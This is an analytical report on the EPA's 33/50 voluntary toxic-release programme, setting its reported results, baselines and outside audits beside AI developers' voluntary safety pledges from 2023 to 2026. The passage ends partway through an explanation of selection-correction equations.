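# The EPA's 33/50 programme and AI developers' voluntary safety pledges: reported results, outside verification and the lessons that carry over

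## The 33/50 programme, its reporting system and AI developers' pledges

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the voluntary 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA later announced that industry had met the second goal a year early. Companies that joined faced no legal penalty for breaking their promises. But a separate law already required factories to report their releases every year, whether or not their owners took part, so researchers could later compare participants with non-participants.

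Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also made voluntary pledges. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, stop building them. Economists asked whether the 33/50 pledges changed what companies did. The same question is harder to answer for the AI pledges, because they began without common data or outside checks. The 33/50 pledges were also unverified, but the programme could draw on data that companies were required to report.

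This section distinguishes between a pledge, a duty to report and an outside check. A voluntary pledge is a public commitment with no legal penalty for breaking it. A duty to report is a legal obligation to disclose figures, which can apply to a company that hasn't pledged anything. In an outside check, an independent party examines the evidence behind the figures. The 33/50 programme combined a pledge with a duty to report, but its design did not include an outside check.

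### The 1986 law and the Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 poisonous gas escaped from the American company Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killing more than 2,500 people and permanently disabling about 50,000 others. Arora and Cason (1994), in the magazine *Resources*, trace the American reporting law to the alarm that followed, when people living near chemical plants wanted to know what those plants were emitting. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Much of the Act dealt with preparing for accidents, but it also required companies to report routine releases, most of which were deliberate and legal. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe this requirement as a last-minute addition that few people noticed. Even the EPA and most environmental groups took little interest,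 because a requirement to publish numbers seemed weak compared with a legal limit backed by penalties.

That addition created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the public database to which covered industrial facilities must report their releases of listed chemicals every year. Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), a facility had to report if it belonged to a manufacturing industry, had at least ten full-time employees and handled more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical during the year. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for a chemical that a plant only used, for instance as a cleaning solvent. For a chemical that it made or processed, the threshold fell from 75,000 pounds for the first forms, due in July 1988, to 50,000 for those due a year later and 25,000 for those due from 1990 onwards.

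The thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, so a big plant that releases almost nothing still has to file, and a small one under the threshold can stay out of the database whatever it emits. For makers and processors, the threshold was 50,000 pounds in 1988, the 33/50 programme's starting year, and lower in 1989, so some smaller ones entered the database only with the 1989 figures. On its own, that would make the later fall in releases look slightly smaller than it was.

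Each form is due on 1 July and covers the previous calendar year. For every listed chemical above its threshold, the facility reports how it uses the chemical, the maximum amount on site at any time (as a range), how it treats or disposes of the chemical, and how much it released into each environmental medium, such as air or water. Because each plant reports each chemical separately, a resident can look up how much toluene a nearby factory released, and a researcher can add up the figures for all of a company's plants.

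A senior official with management responsibility has to sign for the accuracy and completeness of the form. In a copy of the EPA's reporting rule hosted by NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, the official certifies that the amounts are "accurate based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer". The reporting section of the law doesn't require facilities to measure anything. They may use monitoring data that they already collect for other reasons, and otherwise they make "reasonable estimates". The EPA's page *TRI Data Quality Process* still explains that the statutes impose no monitoring burden. The agency does query forms that look odd, such as those with large jumps or the same quantity two years running, but these queries don't measure what a facility actually released.

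Companies can, however, be fined for failing to report. A neighbouring part of the U.S. Code, *Public availability of plans, data sheets, forms, and followup notices*, opens the forms to the public. The provisions after it set penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of the reporting rules, with every further day counting as a new violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to $71,545, according to the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* (2026). The fines apply to bad or missing reports, so a plant that reports an enormous release on time owes nothing if the release breaks no other law.

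A TRI figure is a self-report, meaning that the organisation it describes produced it. Reporting is compulsory, a manager signs the figure, and a company can be fined for withholding it. Most corporate sustainability claims lack these safeguards. Later sections examine how accurate the figures were.

Publishing data on companies' toxic releases was prompting some of them to act before 33/50 existed. Arora and Cason describe how Monsanto learned from the first TRI data that it was one of the country's largest polluters. It promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992, although it was violating no environmental standard at the time. Citizen groups then took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* naming the ten biggest corporate polluters of land, water and air, and prominent companies on those lists went to the EPA with pledges. Because some companies had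 begun cutting under the pressure of disclosure alone, it is harder to credit 33/50 with the later reductions.

### How 33/50 worked

The EPA picked 17 chemicals from the TRI list. *33/50 Program: The Final Record* (EPA, 1999) lists eleven organic chemicals, including benzene, toluene, chloroform and several chlorinated solvents, as well as cyanide compounds and five metals and their compounds (cadmium, chromium, lead, mercury and nickel). According to Arora and Cason, the 17 chemicals were highly toxic, industry produced them in large volumes, and there seemed to be practical ways to prevent the pollution.

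The EPA measured progress by "releases and transfers", meaning the pounds of a chemical released on site plus the pounds sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Shipments to recycling or energy recovery did not count. The goals of 33% and 50% were national, and the EPA measured them across all reporting plants, including those of companies that had ignored its letters. A company could therefore meet its own pledge while the country missed the goal, or the reverse.

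The EPA began by recruiting the heaviest polluters. According to Arora and Cason, it sent the first invitations to 555 companies in February 1991; according to the EPA's own record, it first contacted companies in March, and the group numbered 509, though the agency continued to call it the "Top 600". The letters went to chief executives. By the end of that summer the EPA had invited about 5,000 companies, and it approached another 2,500 over the next three years. A total of 1,294 companies joined, or 13% of those eligible, and their plants accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases and transfers. The first group received most of the EPA's attention, and 64% of its companies joined, compared with fewer than 14% of the smaller companies.

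Each company that joined, called a *participant*, wrote its own pledge, and the EPA encouraged it to choose both the size of the cut and the time frame. Many pledged to cut a set number of pounds from their 1988 levels, and those pledges totalled 370 million pounds. Others tied their goal to production levels, chose a different starting year, pledged to use less of a chemical without saying what would happen to releases, or made a general commitment with no number. A production-based goal did not guarantee lower releases, because a firm could halve its releases per tonne of product, double its output, and meet its goal while releasing as much as before.

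It is not entirely clear how many pledges were quantifiable. The text of the EPA's record lists 1,066 companies with measurable goals against a 1988 baseline, but a table in the same document lists only 779 with quantifiable commitments. General promises without numbers may explain the gap.

In return, participants got public recognition from the EPA, a chance at a special award for outstanding work, regional workshops and access to an information exchange on pollution prevention. They could also look for their cheapest reductions first, which a regulation prescribing a particular technology would not have allowed. The EPA said it would not go easier on participants when enforcing other laws. Arora and Cason found little sign of favouritism. Of 23 companies fined under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993, eight were participants, and those eight paid the highest fines.

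Companies faced no penalty for falling short or dropping out and were, in Arora and Cason's words, "free to renege". But the EPA could look up the results, because every participant's plants had to report to the TRI regardless of the programme. By the EPA's count, 186 of the 779 companies with a calculable pledge missed it. That count relies on the companies' own estimates, which they were required to supply.

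### What AI developers promised

The first set of AI pledges came from the White House in 2023, under President Biden. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

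The eight commitments cover a lot of ground. Companies would

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that amount to the model itself, so that whoever steals them can run it;
4. pay or otherwise reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities;
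5. develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do and the uses they are suited to;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The AI commitments have no unit of measurement comparable to the pounds reported under 33/50. They set no quantity to reduce and no starting level, and their wording is often too vague to settle whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues had to split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies; a later section covers the scores. The range of models covered also changed. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it would have required very little of a company that never expected to overtake GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the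 signing company's own best.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to tell the public about it, which Wang and colleagues call a design flaw. Only the sixth commitment called for companies to publish anything, so a signatory could keep all its promises in private and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The commitments were to run until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The rescission of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them, so they formally remain in effect, still without a monitor.

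The second set of pledges dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine of them had already signed at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which brought in companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

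The Seoul text is more specific. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if it cannot. In the extreme case, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". As with 33/50, each company sets its own targets, though with input from governments and others where appropriate.

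The commitments are cautious about outside checking. Companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases, they should share more with governments or other trusted bodies. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and the company's adherence to its own framework. A company that involved no outsiders, and said so, would meet the literal terms of that promise. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

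METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted four more companies joining after Seoul and twelve with published policies by December 2025, about ten months after the deadline (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Ten of the twelve are among the original sixteen signatories. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, are not on the list.

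Some of the published policies also omit part of what companies agreed to in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. The four companies whose policies lack them (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) had all signed the Seoul text, which includes a promise not to develop a model in the extreme case. Most of the policies deal with catastrophic misuse such as biological weapons, while Cohere's covers things like malware and insecure code. The EPA could add up 370 million pounds of pledges from hundreds of companies, but the twelve AI policies can't be added up because each uses its own thresholds. Part of the Seoul promise is now law in California, where large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it.

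On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a third pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets, are not among them. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will also work with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and that a committee of its board will evaluate the auditors' reports.

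This is the first of the three pledges to centre on an outside auditor. It still has no announced enforcement mechanism; Trump called it "morally binding". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes as a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. As of early December 2026, the outside check is still only planned. Its value will depend on what the auditors get to see and who besides the board reads their reports.

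### Telling whether a pledge changed anything

Suppose a paint factory released 100,000 pounds of solvent in 1988, joined a voluntary programme in 1991 and reported 50,000 pounds for 1995. The size of the reduction depends on the *baseline*, the level it is measured against. Against the 1988 level, the cut is 50%. But if releases had already fallen to 80,000 pounds by the time the factory joined, the cut since joining is 37.5%, and the programme can hardly have caused the earlier drop.

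Even 37.5% may overstate the programme's effect, which has to be measured against the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the programme. Suppose the owners were going to replace an old coating line in 1993 anyway, which would have brought releases down to 60,000 pounds. Joining then reduced 1995 releases by 10,000 pounds, the difference between 60,000 and 50,000.

Nobody can observe the 60,000, so an evaluator looks for a stand-in, such as a similar factory that did not join. Suppose that one also started at 100,000 pounds in 1988 and reported 75,000 for 1995. The comparison suggests that joining saved 25,000 pounds, which is wrong by 15,000, because the first factory had a new coating line on the way and the second did not. This error is a *selection effect*: a difference between joiners and non-joiners that existed before joining and looks like a result of it. In thousands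 of pounds,

apparent effect (25) = true effect (10) + selection effect (15).

These calculations assume that the self-reported figure of 50,000 pounds is accurate. *External verification* would mean that someone independent checked it, using the purchase records and perhaps a measuring instrument. If that person found 58,000 pounds, the effect would be 2,000 pounds rather than 10,000.

Selection makes the effect of 33/50 harder to measure, because the companies that joined differed from those that did not. Arora and Cason found that large firms, firms emitting many different chemicals and firms in industries with high advertising spending were more likely to join. According to EPA figures, between 1988 and 1990, before the agency sent any letters, the companies that would later join cut their releases and transfers by about 20%, and the rest by about 7%. Anyone can make this comparison,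 because 8,873 non-participating companies filed the same forms for the same years. Evaluators of 33/50 therefore have a common baseline and a large comparison group, and mainly lack verification of the reported figures.

The AI pledges lacked each of these pieces at the start. Nobody had recorded in a common format how well developers were guarding their model weights in June 2023, so there is no baseline for measuring improvement. There are also few companies to compare the signatories with. The UK government described the Seoul signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world, which gives the pledge wide reach but leaves few similar companies outside it. And some signatories were already doing what they promised. The first safety frameworks of the Seoul kind appeared in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and OpenAI pointed out in the press release for Seoul that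 it had adopted its own the year before. Counting those frameworks as results of Seoul would be the same mistake as crediting 33/50 with the reductions of 1989.

As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did for each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. This would put a claim about the counterfactual on record, but the claim would still be self-reported. Unlike TRI forms, the reports would come only from companies that had chosen to sign.

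## The official totals and what they counted

In March 1999, just over three years after 33/50 ended, the EPA published its Final Record of the programme. By its count, releases and transfers of the 17 targeted chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 1,265 million in 1990, 748 million in 1994 and 672 million in 1995, which was 55% below the 1988 total. The 1994 total was half the 1988 total, so the EPA concluded that industry had reached the 50% goal a year early, "primarily through program participants' efforts".

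These totals shifted a little over the years because plants can correct their old forms at any time. An earlier EPA progress report put the 1995 goal at 744 million pounds, and by 1999 revisions to the 1988 data had raised it to 748 million. On the 1999 figures, the 1994 total was about 370,000 pounds above the 1995 goal. That gap of 0.02 percentage points is too small to matter, and the choice of starting year matters much more.

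### The reductions before 1991

Releases and transfers fell by 231 million pounds in 1989 and 1990, before the EPA sent any invitations, which was 28% of the total fall of 824 million pounds between 1988 and 1995. Measured from 1990, the fall by 1995 was 46.9%, short of the 50% goal. Industry would have reached 50% in 1996, a year after the deadline, rather than in 1994.

The companies' own pledges have the same problem. The 779 companies with calculable pledges had promised to cut 370 million pounds, and by 1995 they had cut 507 million. But they had made about 164 million pounds of those cuts, equal to 44% of what they pledged, by 1990, before the EPA had asked them for anything. Between 1990 and 1995 they cut about 343 million pounds, slightly less than they had promised. As a group, the 186 companies that missed their pledges cut 15 million pounds before the programme began, and then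 their releases and transfers rose by 1% while it ran.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published two reports touching on the programme in September 1994. The shorter one, *Toxic Substances* (1994), reports that EPA officials chose 1988 as the baseline because its data were the most accurate and current available when the programme began, and because they wanted to recognise what companies had already achieved on their own. Those are decent reasons for a scheme that gives recognition, but the early baseline makes the headline total a poor measure of what the scheme caused. *Toxic Substances* describes a company in Virginia that released 646,000 pounds of dichloromethane, one of the 17 chemicals, in 1988, then changed to a harmless substitute and released none by 1990. The cut seems to have been a real improvement, but it counted in full towards the 50% even though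 the company had finished it before 33/50 existed.

The EPA also published the totals separately for companies that joined and companies that did not, which makes a finer split possible.

| Releases and transfers, million pounds | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Fall 1988–90 | Fall 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 934.5 | 743.4 | 337.5 | 191.1 | 405.9 |
| Non-participants | 561.6 | 521.9 | 334.8 | 39.7 | 187.1 |
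| All companies | 1,496.1 | 1,265.3 | 672.3 | 230.9 | 592.9 |

(The EPA's own table prints 895.5 million pounds as the total reduction from 1988 to 1995. That is the fall to 1996, and the correct figure is 823.8 million.)

The EPA's phrase about participants' efforts holds up in the sense that they made 72% of the total reduction. Without their cuts from before 1991, their share drops to 49%, or 406 million pounds. This is the part of the fall that 33/50 could most directly have caused, but it is not an estimate of the programme's effect, since many of these companies would presumably have kept cutting anyway.

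### Two comparisons that disagree

Between 1990 and 1995, participants cut their releases and transfers by 54.6% and non-participants by 35.8%. Some or all of this difference may not be due to joining, because the future participants had also cut faster in the two years before the programme, by 20.5% against 7.1%. If joining changed what companies did, one would expect the participants' lead to grow once the programme started.

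Checking this takes a little care, because one period lasts two years and the other five. The EPA divided each percentage by the number of years, which gave a fall in all targeted releases of just under 8% a year before the programme and just over 9% during it. That method understates a long decline, since each year's percentage applies to a smaller remainder. A log rate avoids the problem. It is the natural logarithm of the starting amount divided by the final amount, spread evenly over the years. For participants before the programme,

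ln(934.5 ÷ 743.4) ÷ 2 = 0.114, or 11.4 points a year.

For small changes, a point is close to one per cent. The EPA did not publish the rates below, which are calculated from the totals in the Final Record. The second half of the table compares the 17 targeted chemicals with all other chemicals that stayed on the TRI list throughout.

| Rate of decline, log points a year | 1988–90 | 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|
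| Participants | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Non-participants | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| **Gap** | **7.8** | **6.9** |
| Targeted chemicals | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Other TRI chemicals | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| **Gap** | **0.7** | **6.8** |

Participants made cuts faster after 1990, but non-participants sped up slightly more, so the gap between them did not widen and joining made no visible difference on this comparison. Measured in pounds, participants' annual cuts fell from about 96 million before the programme to 81 million during it, while non-participants' cuts rose from 20 million to 37 million.

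The comparison between chemicals points the other way. In the two years before the programme, totals for the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 15.4%, nearly the same as the 14.3% fall for the rest of the inventory. After 1990, the targeted chemicals fell by 47% and the others by only 25%.

Neither comparison is strong evidence. There are only two years of earlier data, in which total releases and transfers of the targeted chemicals fell by 4.9% (1989) and 11.1% (1990). Those figures are too few and too far apart to show what the normal pace was. The rates also are not adjusted for changes in how much companies produced, and they count a company as a participant from 1988 onwards even if it joined in 1993.

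A one-year spike in Utah also affects the result. Participants' plants there reported 5.6 million pounds in 1988, 37.0 million in 1990 and 3.1 million in 1995. The spike makes participants' reductions look slower before the programme and faster during it. Without Utah, participants' lead over non-participants shrinks from 10.2 points a year to 6.1, which further weakens the evidence that joining had an effect. The spike also slightly exaggerates the later fall in the targeted chemicals, which was 45.5% from 1990 to 1995 without Utah.

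At least two explanations could reconcile the two results. The programme may have influenced companies that never joined. EPA officials told the GAO that they believed this, and it is plausible, since thousands of chief executives received a letter naming the same 17 chemicals. If so, non-participants don't show what would have happened without 33/50, and comparing participants with them understates the programme's effect. Participants may also have used up their cheapest reductions by 1990, so that just keeping their lead took extra effort.

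Another possible explanation, and a strong one, is that expected regulation pushed every company to cut these particular chemicals. According to the longer of the two auditors' reports, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), the EPA deliberately picked chemicals that it was due to regulate under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Air emissions made up about three quarters of the 1988 total. A plant that emitted these chemicals could therefore expect binding limits within some years, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. Under the amendments, a plant could also get six extra years to comply if it cut its emissions by 90 to 95% before the EPA proposed a standard. Few companies took up that offer (the EPA had 40 active applications in September 1994), so the expected limits probably mattered more than the extra time.

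The results after the programme ended fit this explanation fairly well. In 1996 the totals for the targeted chemicals fell by another 10.7%, while those for the other chemicals hardly changed. The EPA lists this among its key findings. Non-participants cut their totals by 11.0% that year and participants by 10.4%, which is not what one would expect if lasting habits formed under 33/50 were driving the fall. Statistical studies comparing the two groups use data on individual companies or plants to deal with some of these problems.

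### The ban on an ozone-depleting solvent

The other cause is well known for one of the 17 chemicals, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane (TCA), also called methyl chloroform. TCA damages the ozone layer, and later amendments brought it under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 international treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. The schedule in *Annex B*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required developed countries to freeze production and consumption at the 1989 level from January 1993, halve them from January 1994 and end them in January 1996, with possible exemptions for essential uses. The EPA's schedule for the United States added a step, requiring cuts of 50% for 1994, 70% for 1995 and 100% for 1996.

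Companies that joined 33/50 in 1991 did not yet face the 1996 deadline. EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* recounts that the agency's first rule, issued in July 1992, would have let production continue until at least 2000. So 33/50 may have persuaded some of these companies to give up TCA sooner than they otherwise would have. But TCA production was going to end anyway, and factories could not have kept releasing the solvent for long afterwards.

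TCA accounts for 27% of the reduction in all 17 chemicals between 1990 and 1995. Its releases and transfers fell from 201 million pounds in 1988 to 182 million in 1990, less than 25 million in 1995 and under 10 million in 1996. Carbon tetrachloride, the other ozone depleter on the list, was under the same kind of ban, but it makes little difference to the total because its releases and transfers were only 5 million pounds in 1988.

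The EPA's Final Record acknowledges near the top that the largest reductions came from the phase-out, but adds that the other chemicals also fell by 50% from 1988 to 1995. That is correct to the nearest percent, since the remaining 15 chemicals fell from 1,290 million pounds to 647 million, or by 49.9%. Measured from 1990 instead of 1988, their fall to 1995 was 40%.

That is still well above the 25% for other TRI chemicals, so the ban explains only part of the difference. If the earlier calculation is repeated without the two ozone depleters, the targeted chemicals' lead over the others grows from 1.2 points a year to 4.4, compared with 0.7 to 6.8 when they are included. The ban therefore accounts for roughly half of the widening. The rest is due to 33/50, the coming air regulations and any other causes, but it is impossible to tell from these totals how much each contributed.

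### The auditors' findings in 1994

While the programme was still running, the GAO questioned how much of the reported reduction was due to it. By 1992, the last year of data the GAO used, the reported total had fallen by 596 million pounds, or 40%, well past the interim goal of 33%. The GAO found that about 40% of this reduction came before the programme began and about 26% came from companies that had not joined. It concluded that most of the reduction could not readily be credited to 33/50.

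These two shares overlap because companies that never joined made some of the early cuts, so adding the shares to get 66% would count those cuts twice. According to the EPA's figures in the same report, participants cut 246 million pounds in 1991 and 1992, which is 41% of the reduction since 1988.

The auditors' 40% for cuts before the programme may seem to conflict with the 28% given earlier. Both are right for their periods. The pounds cut in 1989 and 1990 stay the same, while the total they are compared with grows as later years come in. On the 1999 figures,

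- up to 1992: 231 ÷ 598 = 39%;
- up to 1995: 231 ÷ 824 = 28%.

Critics of the programme can quote the first number and defenders the second, but neither shows what would have happened after 1990 without 33/50.

The GAO also pointed out that the programme would have missed its interim goal without the non-participants' cuts. By the final figures, the same is true of the 1995 goal, which required a cut of 748 million pounds; participants cut 597 million. But this test is slightly unfair to participants, because the goal was national and they were responsible for only 62% of the baseline. They cut their own share by 64%. The GAO's point counts against the EPA's habit of presenting a national total as the programme's achievement, but it doesn't show that participants did too little.

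Another of the auditors' arguments was weaker than it looked. TRI chemicals outside the programme had fallen by 34% from 1988 to 1992, not far behind the 40% for the targeted ones, and the auditors took this as a sign that other causes were at work. However, much of the fall in the other chemicals may have come from a change in reporting. In 1989 the EPA began to let plants report ammonium sulfate as ammonia. Reported releases of ammonium sulfate dropped from over 600 million pounds in 1988 to under 18 million in 1990, while those of ammonia rose by about 190 million. The GAO's shorter report puts the net "paper" reduction at about 400 million pounds. If the longer report's total included all of that, removing it would leave a fall of about 28%. The EPA's 1999 comparison avoids this problem by leaving out ammonia and every chemical added to or removed from the list during the period.

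The EPA replied in 1994 that the programme should be judged by what happened after it started. From 1990 to 1992 the targeted chemicals fell by 29% and the others by 12%, while participants made cuts of 34%, compared with 22% for non-participants. The comparison between chemicals is stronger evidence because, as the earlier comparisons show, the targeted chemicals had not really been falling faster than the others before 1991, whereas participants had already been cutting faster than non-participants. Officials accepted most of the auditors' facts but thought the agency deserved more credit.

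The auditors were also cautious because a factory that makes less usually releases less. The EPA had surveyed more than 1,200 plants about changes between 1989 and 1990, and nearly 70% of them attributed at least part of the change to production levels. Such reductions can disappear when orders recover. The survey covered the whole inventory and only one pair of years, so it does not prove that a slump explains the fall in the 17 chemicals. But the EPA already collected production data and was not using it to adjust its totals. Checks on the accuracy of the reported releases raise separate doubts.

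In *Promoting Industry-Initiated Environmental Programs*, a committee of the US National Academies likewise observed that the EPA's evaluation could not separate the effect of 33/50 from that of other programmes, regulations and market trends. The committee cited a 1995 study by INFORM, a non-profit research group, which found that companies were responding to many pressures at once, including regulation, costs, local communities, the press and investors. It also cited a 1994 survey by the Manufacturers Alliance in which companies most often said they had joined to show support for voluntary programmes as an alternative to mandatory ones. Companies with that motive had a reason to make sure the totals looked good. This may well have led to real cuts, but it gave them no particular reason to prefer one way of cutting over another.

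### How much of it was prevention

The EPA preferred companies to stop producing toxic waste in the first place, which it called source reduction. A furniture maker achieves this by switching to a water-based varnish, but not by burning off the fumes from the old one, even if releases fall by the same amount. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 put source reduction first, followed by recycling, then treatment, with disposal or release as the last resort. The EPA described 33/50 as its showcase for source reduction, although participants could use any method.

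In September 1991 the EPA proposed to ask every plant in the TRI how much waste it had prevented by making changes at the source. According to the GAO, the agency said the information would help determine whether prevention "can succeed on a voluntary basis". Several states supported the idea, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which had to approve the form under the Paperwork Reduction Act, objected. It argued that the 1990 law required companies to report only which prevention practices they used, not the quantities prevented, and that the question would burden industry. In May 1992 it approved an interim form that asked plants to name their practices, on condition that the EPA left out the question about quantities.

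The budget office reasonably suggested that the EPA survey a sample of companies instead. The missing figure would have been each plant's own guess at what would otherwise have happened. Some manufacturers ran more than 100 processes with a changing mix of products, and often had no data system that could link each product to the waste it caused. A careful survey of a few hundred plants might have produced better numbers than a compulsory question that thousands of plants answered badly. The GAO said either approach would do, as long as the EPA collected some data.

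The EPA could also have required participants to report how they made their cuts, but it feared that this would deter companies from joining. Its undemanding approach helped to recruit 1,294 companies, but they generally didn't volunteer the information, so the agency couldn't say how the cuts had been made.

Scattered surveys give some idea of how common source reduction was, but they don't agree. Texas officials questioned a sample of plants at the GAO's request in 1993, and over 81% of those that answered said they had used source reduction or pollution prevention. In the EPA's survey for 1989 and 1990, the share was 40%. In 1991, plants reported some source reduction on 33% of TRI forms for targeted chemicals and 23% of forms for others, and by 1995 the shares had fallen to 29% and 20%. The targeted chemicals' lead, which the EPA presents as a success, already existed in 1991, the first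 year of reporting, and did not grow. None of these figures measures how many pounds the practices prevented.

From 1991, plants also had to report what happened to all waste containing a listed chemical, including what they recycled, burned for energy or treated. These data are the best indirect evidence on prevention. The figures for the targeted chemicals are below.

| Million pounds | 1991 | 1995 | Change |
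|---|---|---|---|
| Released or disposed of | 884 | 576 | −309 |
| Treated | 563 | 819 | +257 |
| Recycled | 3,201 | 3,266 | +65 |
| Burned for energy | 953 | 839 | −114 |
| **All production-related waste** | **5,601** | **5,500** | **−101** |

Releases fell by a third, but total waste fell by less than 2%. Plants still generated most of the chemicals they no longer released, but they treated more of them. The EPA itself wrote that plants had reduced releases "largely by increasing their use of treatment options". Nearly all of the extra treatment took place on site, which the 33/50 count left out, so a plant that installed an incinerator got full credit for the reduction. Treatment doesn't prevent waste, but it is still useful because a destroyed chemical harms fewer people than one in the air.

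Waste from the targeted chemicals fell slightly while waste from the other TRI chemicals rose by 1.7%, and the EPA treated the contrast as a point in the programme's favour. The contrast was due to TCA. Waste containing it dropped by 231 million pounds, more than twice the total drop for the targeted chemicals. Without the two ozone depleters, waste from the remaining 15 chemicals rose by 2.1%, slightly faster than in the comparison group. Output may have risen too, so companies could have been generating less waste per unit of product, but the totals do not show whether they were.

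Citizens Fund, a public interest group, criticised the programme in 1994 for failing to find out how much of the reduction came from prevention. The EPA answered that 33/50 encouraged prevention but did not require it, and that its goal was to reduce releases and transfers. That is a fair description of the goal, but it leaves open how well the programme worked as a showcase. In a later report, the GAO again told the EPA to obtain accurate data on the quantity of emissions reduced, according to EHS Today's *GAO*, an article in a workplace safety trade magazine.

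## Statistical studies comparing participants with non-participants

The EPA's totals compare groups of companies that already differed before the programme began. Since the late 1990s, economists have used the TRI forms of individual companies and plants to estimate how much of the fall in releases came from joining. Their estimates range from a large effect to none. Two economists named Khanna worked on several of the papers. Madhu Khanna, of the University of Illinois, has mostly found that joining reduced releases, while Neha Khanna, of Binghamton University, found in her earlier studies with Martina Vidovic that it did not.

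### Estimating what would have happened without joining

Most of these studies use two equations. The participation equation describes who joins:

Bᵢ = γ·wᵢ + uᵢ, where Pᵢ = 1 if Bᵢ > 0, and Pᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Here i is a company or plant, and Bᵢ is the net benefit it expects from joining. The list wᵢ contains characteristics researchers can observe, such as size, past releases and past inspections, and γ contains the weight of each. The term uᵢ covers what they cannot observe, such as a manager's concern about pollution. Researchers cannot observe Bᵢ, only Pᵢ, which is 1 if the company or plant joined and 0 if it did not. If uᵢ follows a standard normal distribution, this is a probit model, and the probability of joining is Φ(γ·wᵢ), where Φ is that distribution's cumulative function.

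The emissions equation describes releases:

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + dₜ + β·xᵢₜ + θPᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the company's releases in year t. The constant aᵢ accounts for anything about the company that stays the same over time, and dₜ accounts for anything that affects every company in year t, such as a recession. The list xᵢₜ contains other observable influences, such as the number of employees, and β contains their weights. The remainder is eᵢₜ. Pᵢₜ changes from 0 to 1 when the company joins. The effect of joining is θ, and a negative θ means lower releases. For a participant, the counterfactual is what the equation predicts when Pᵢₜ is 0.

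The estimate of θ, the effect of joining, is accurate only if joining is uncorrelated with eᵢₜ, the unexplained variation in releases. If a manager who cares about pollution signs the pledge but would have cut releases anyway, then uᵢ, the unobserved influences on joining, is correlated with eᵢₜ, and the estimate includes a selection effect.

One remedy is a selection correction. Researchers use the participation equation to work out the expected value of uᵢ, given whether the company joined, and add it to the emissions equation as an extra variable:

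Mᵢ = φ ÷ Φ for a company that joined, and Mᵢ = −φ ÷ (1 − Φ) for one that did not,

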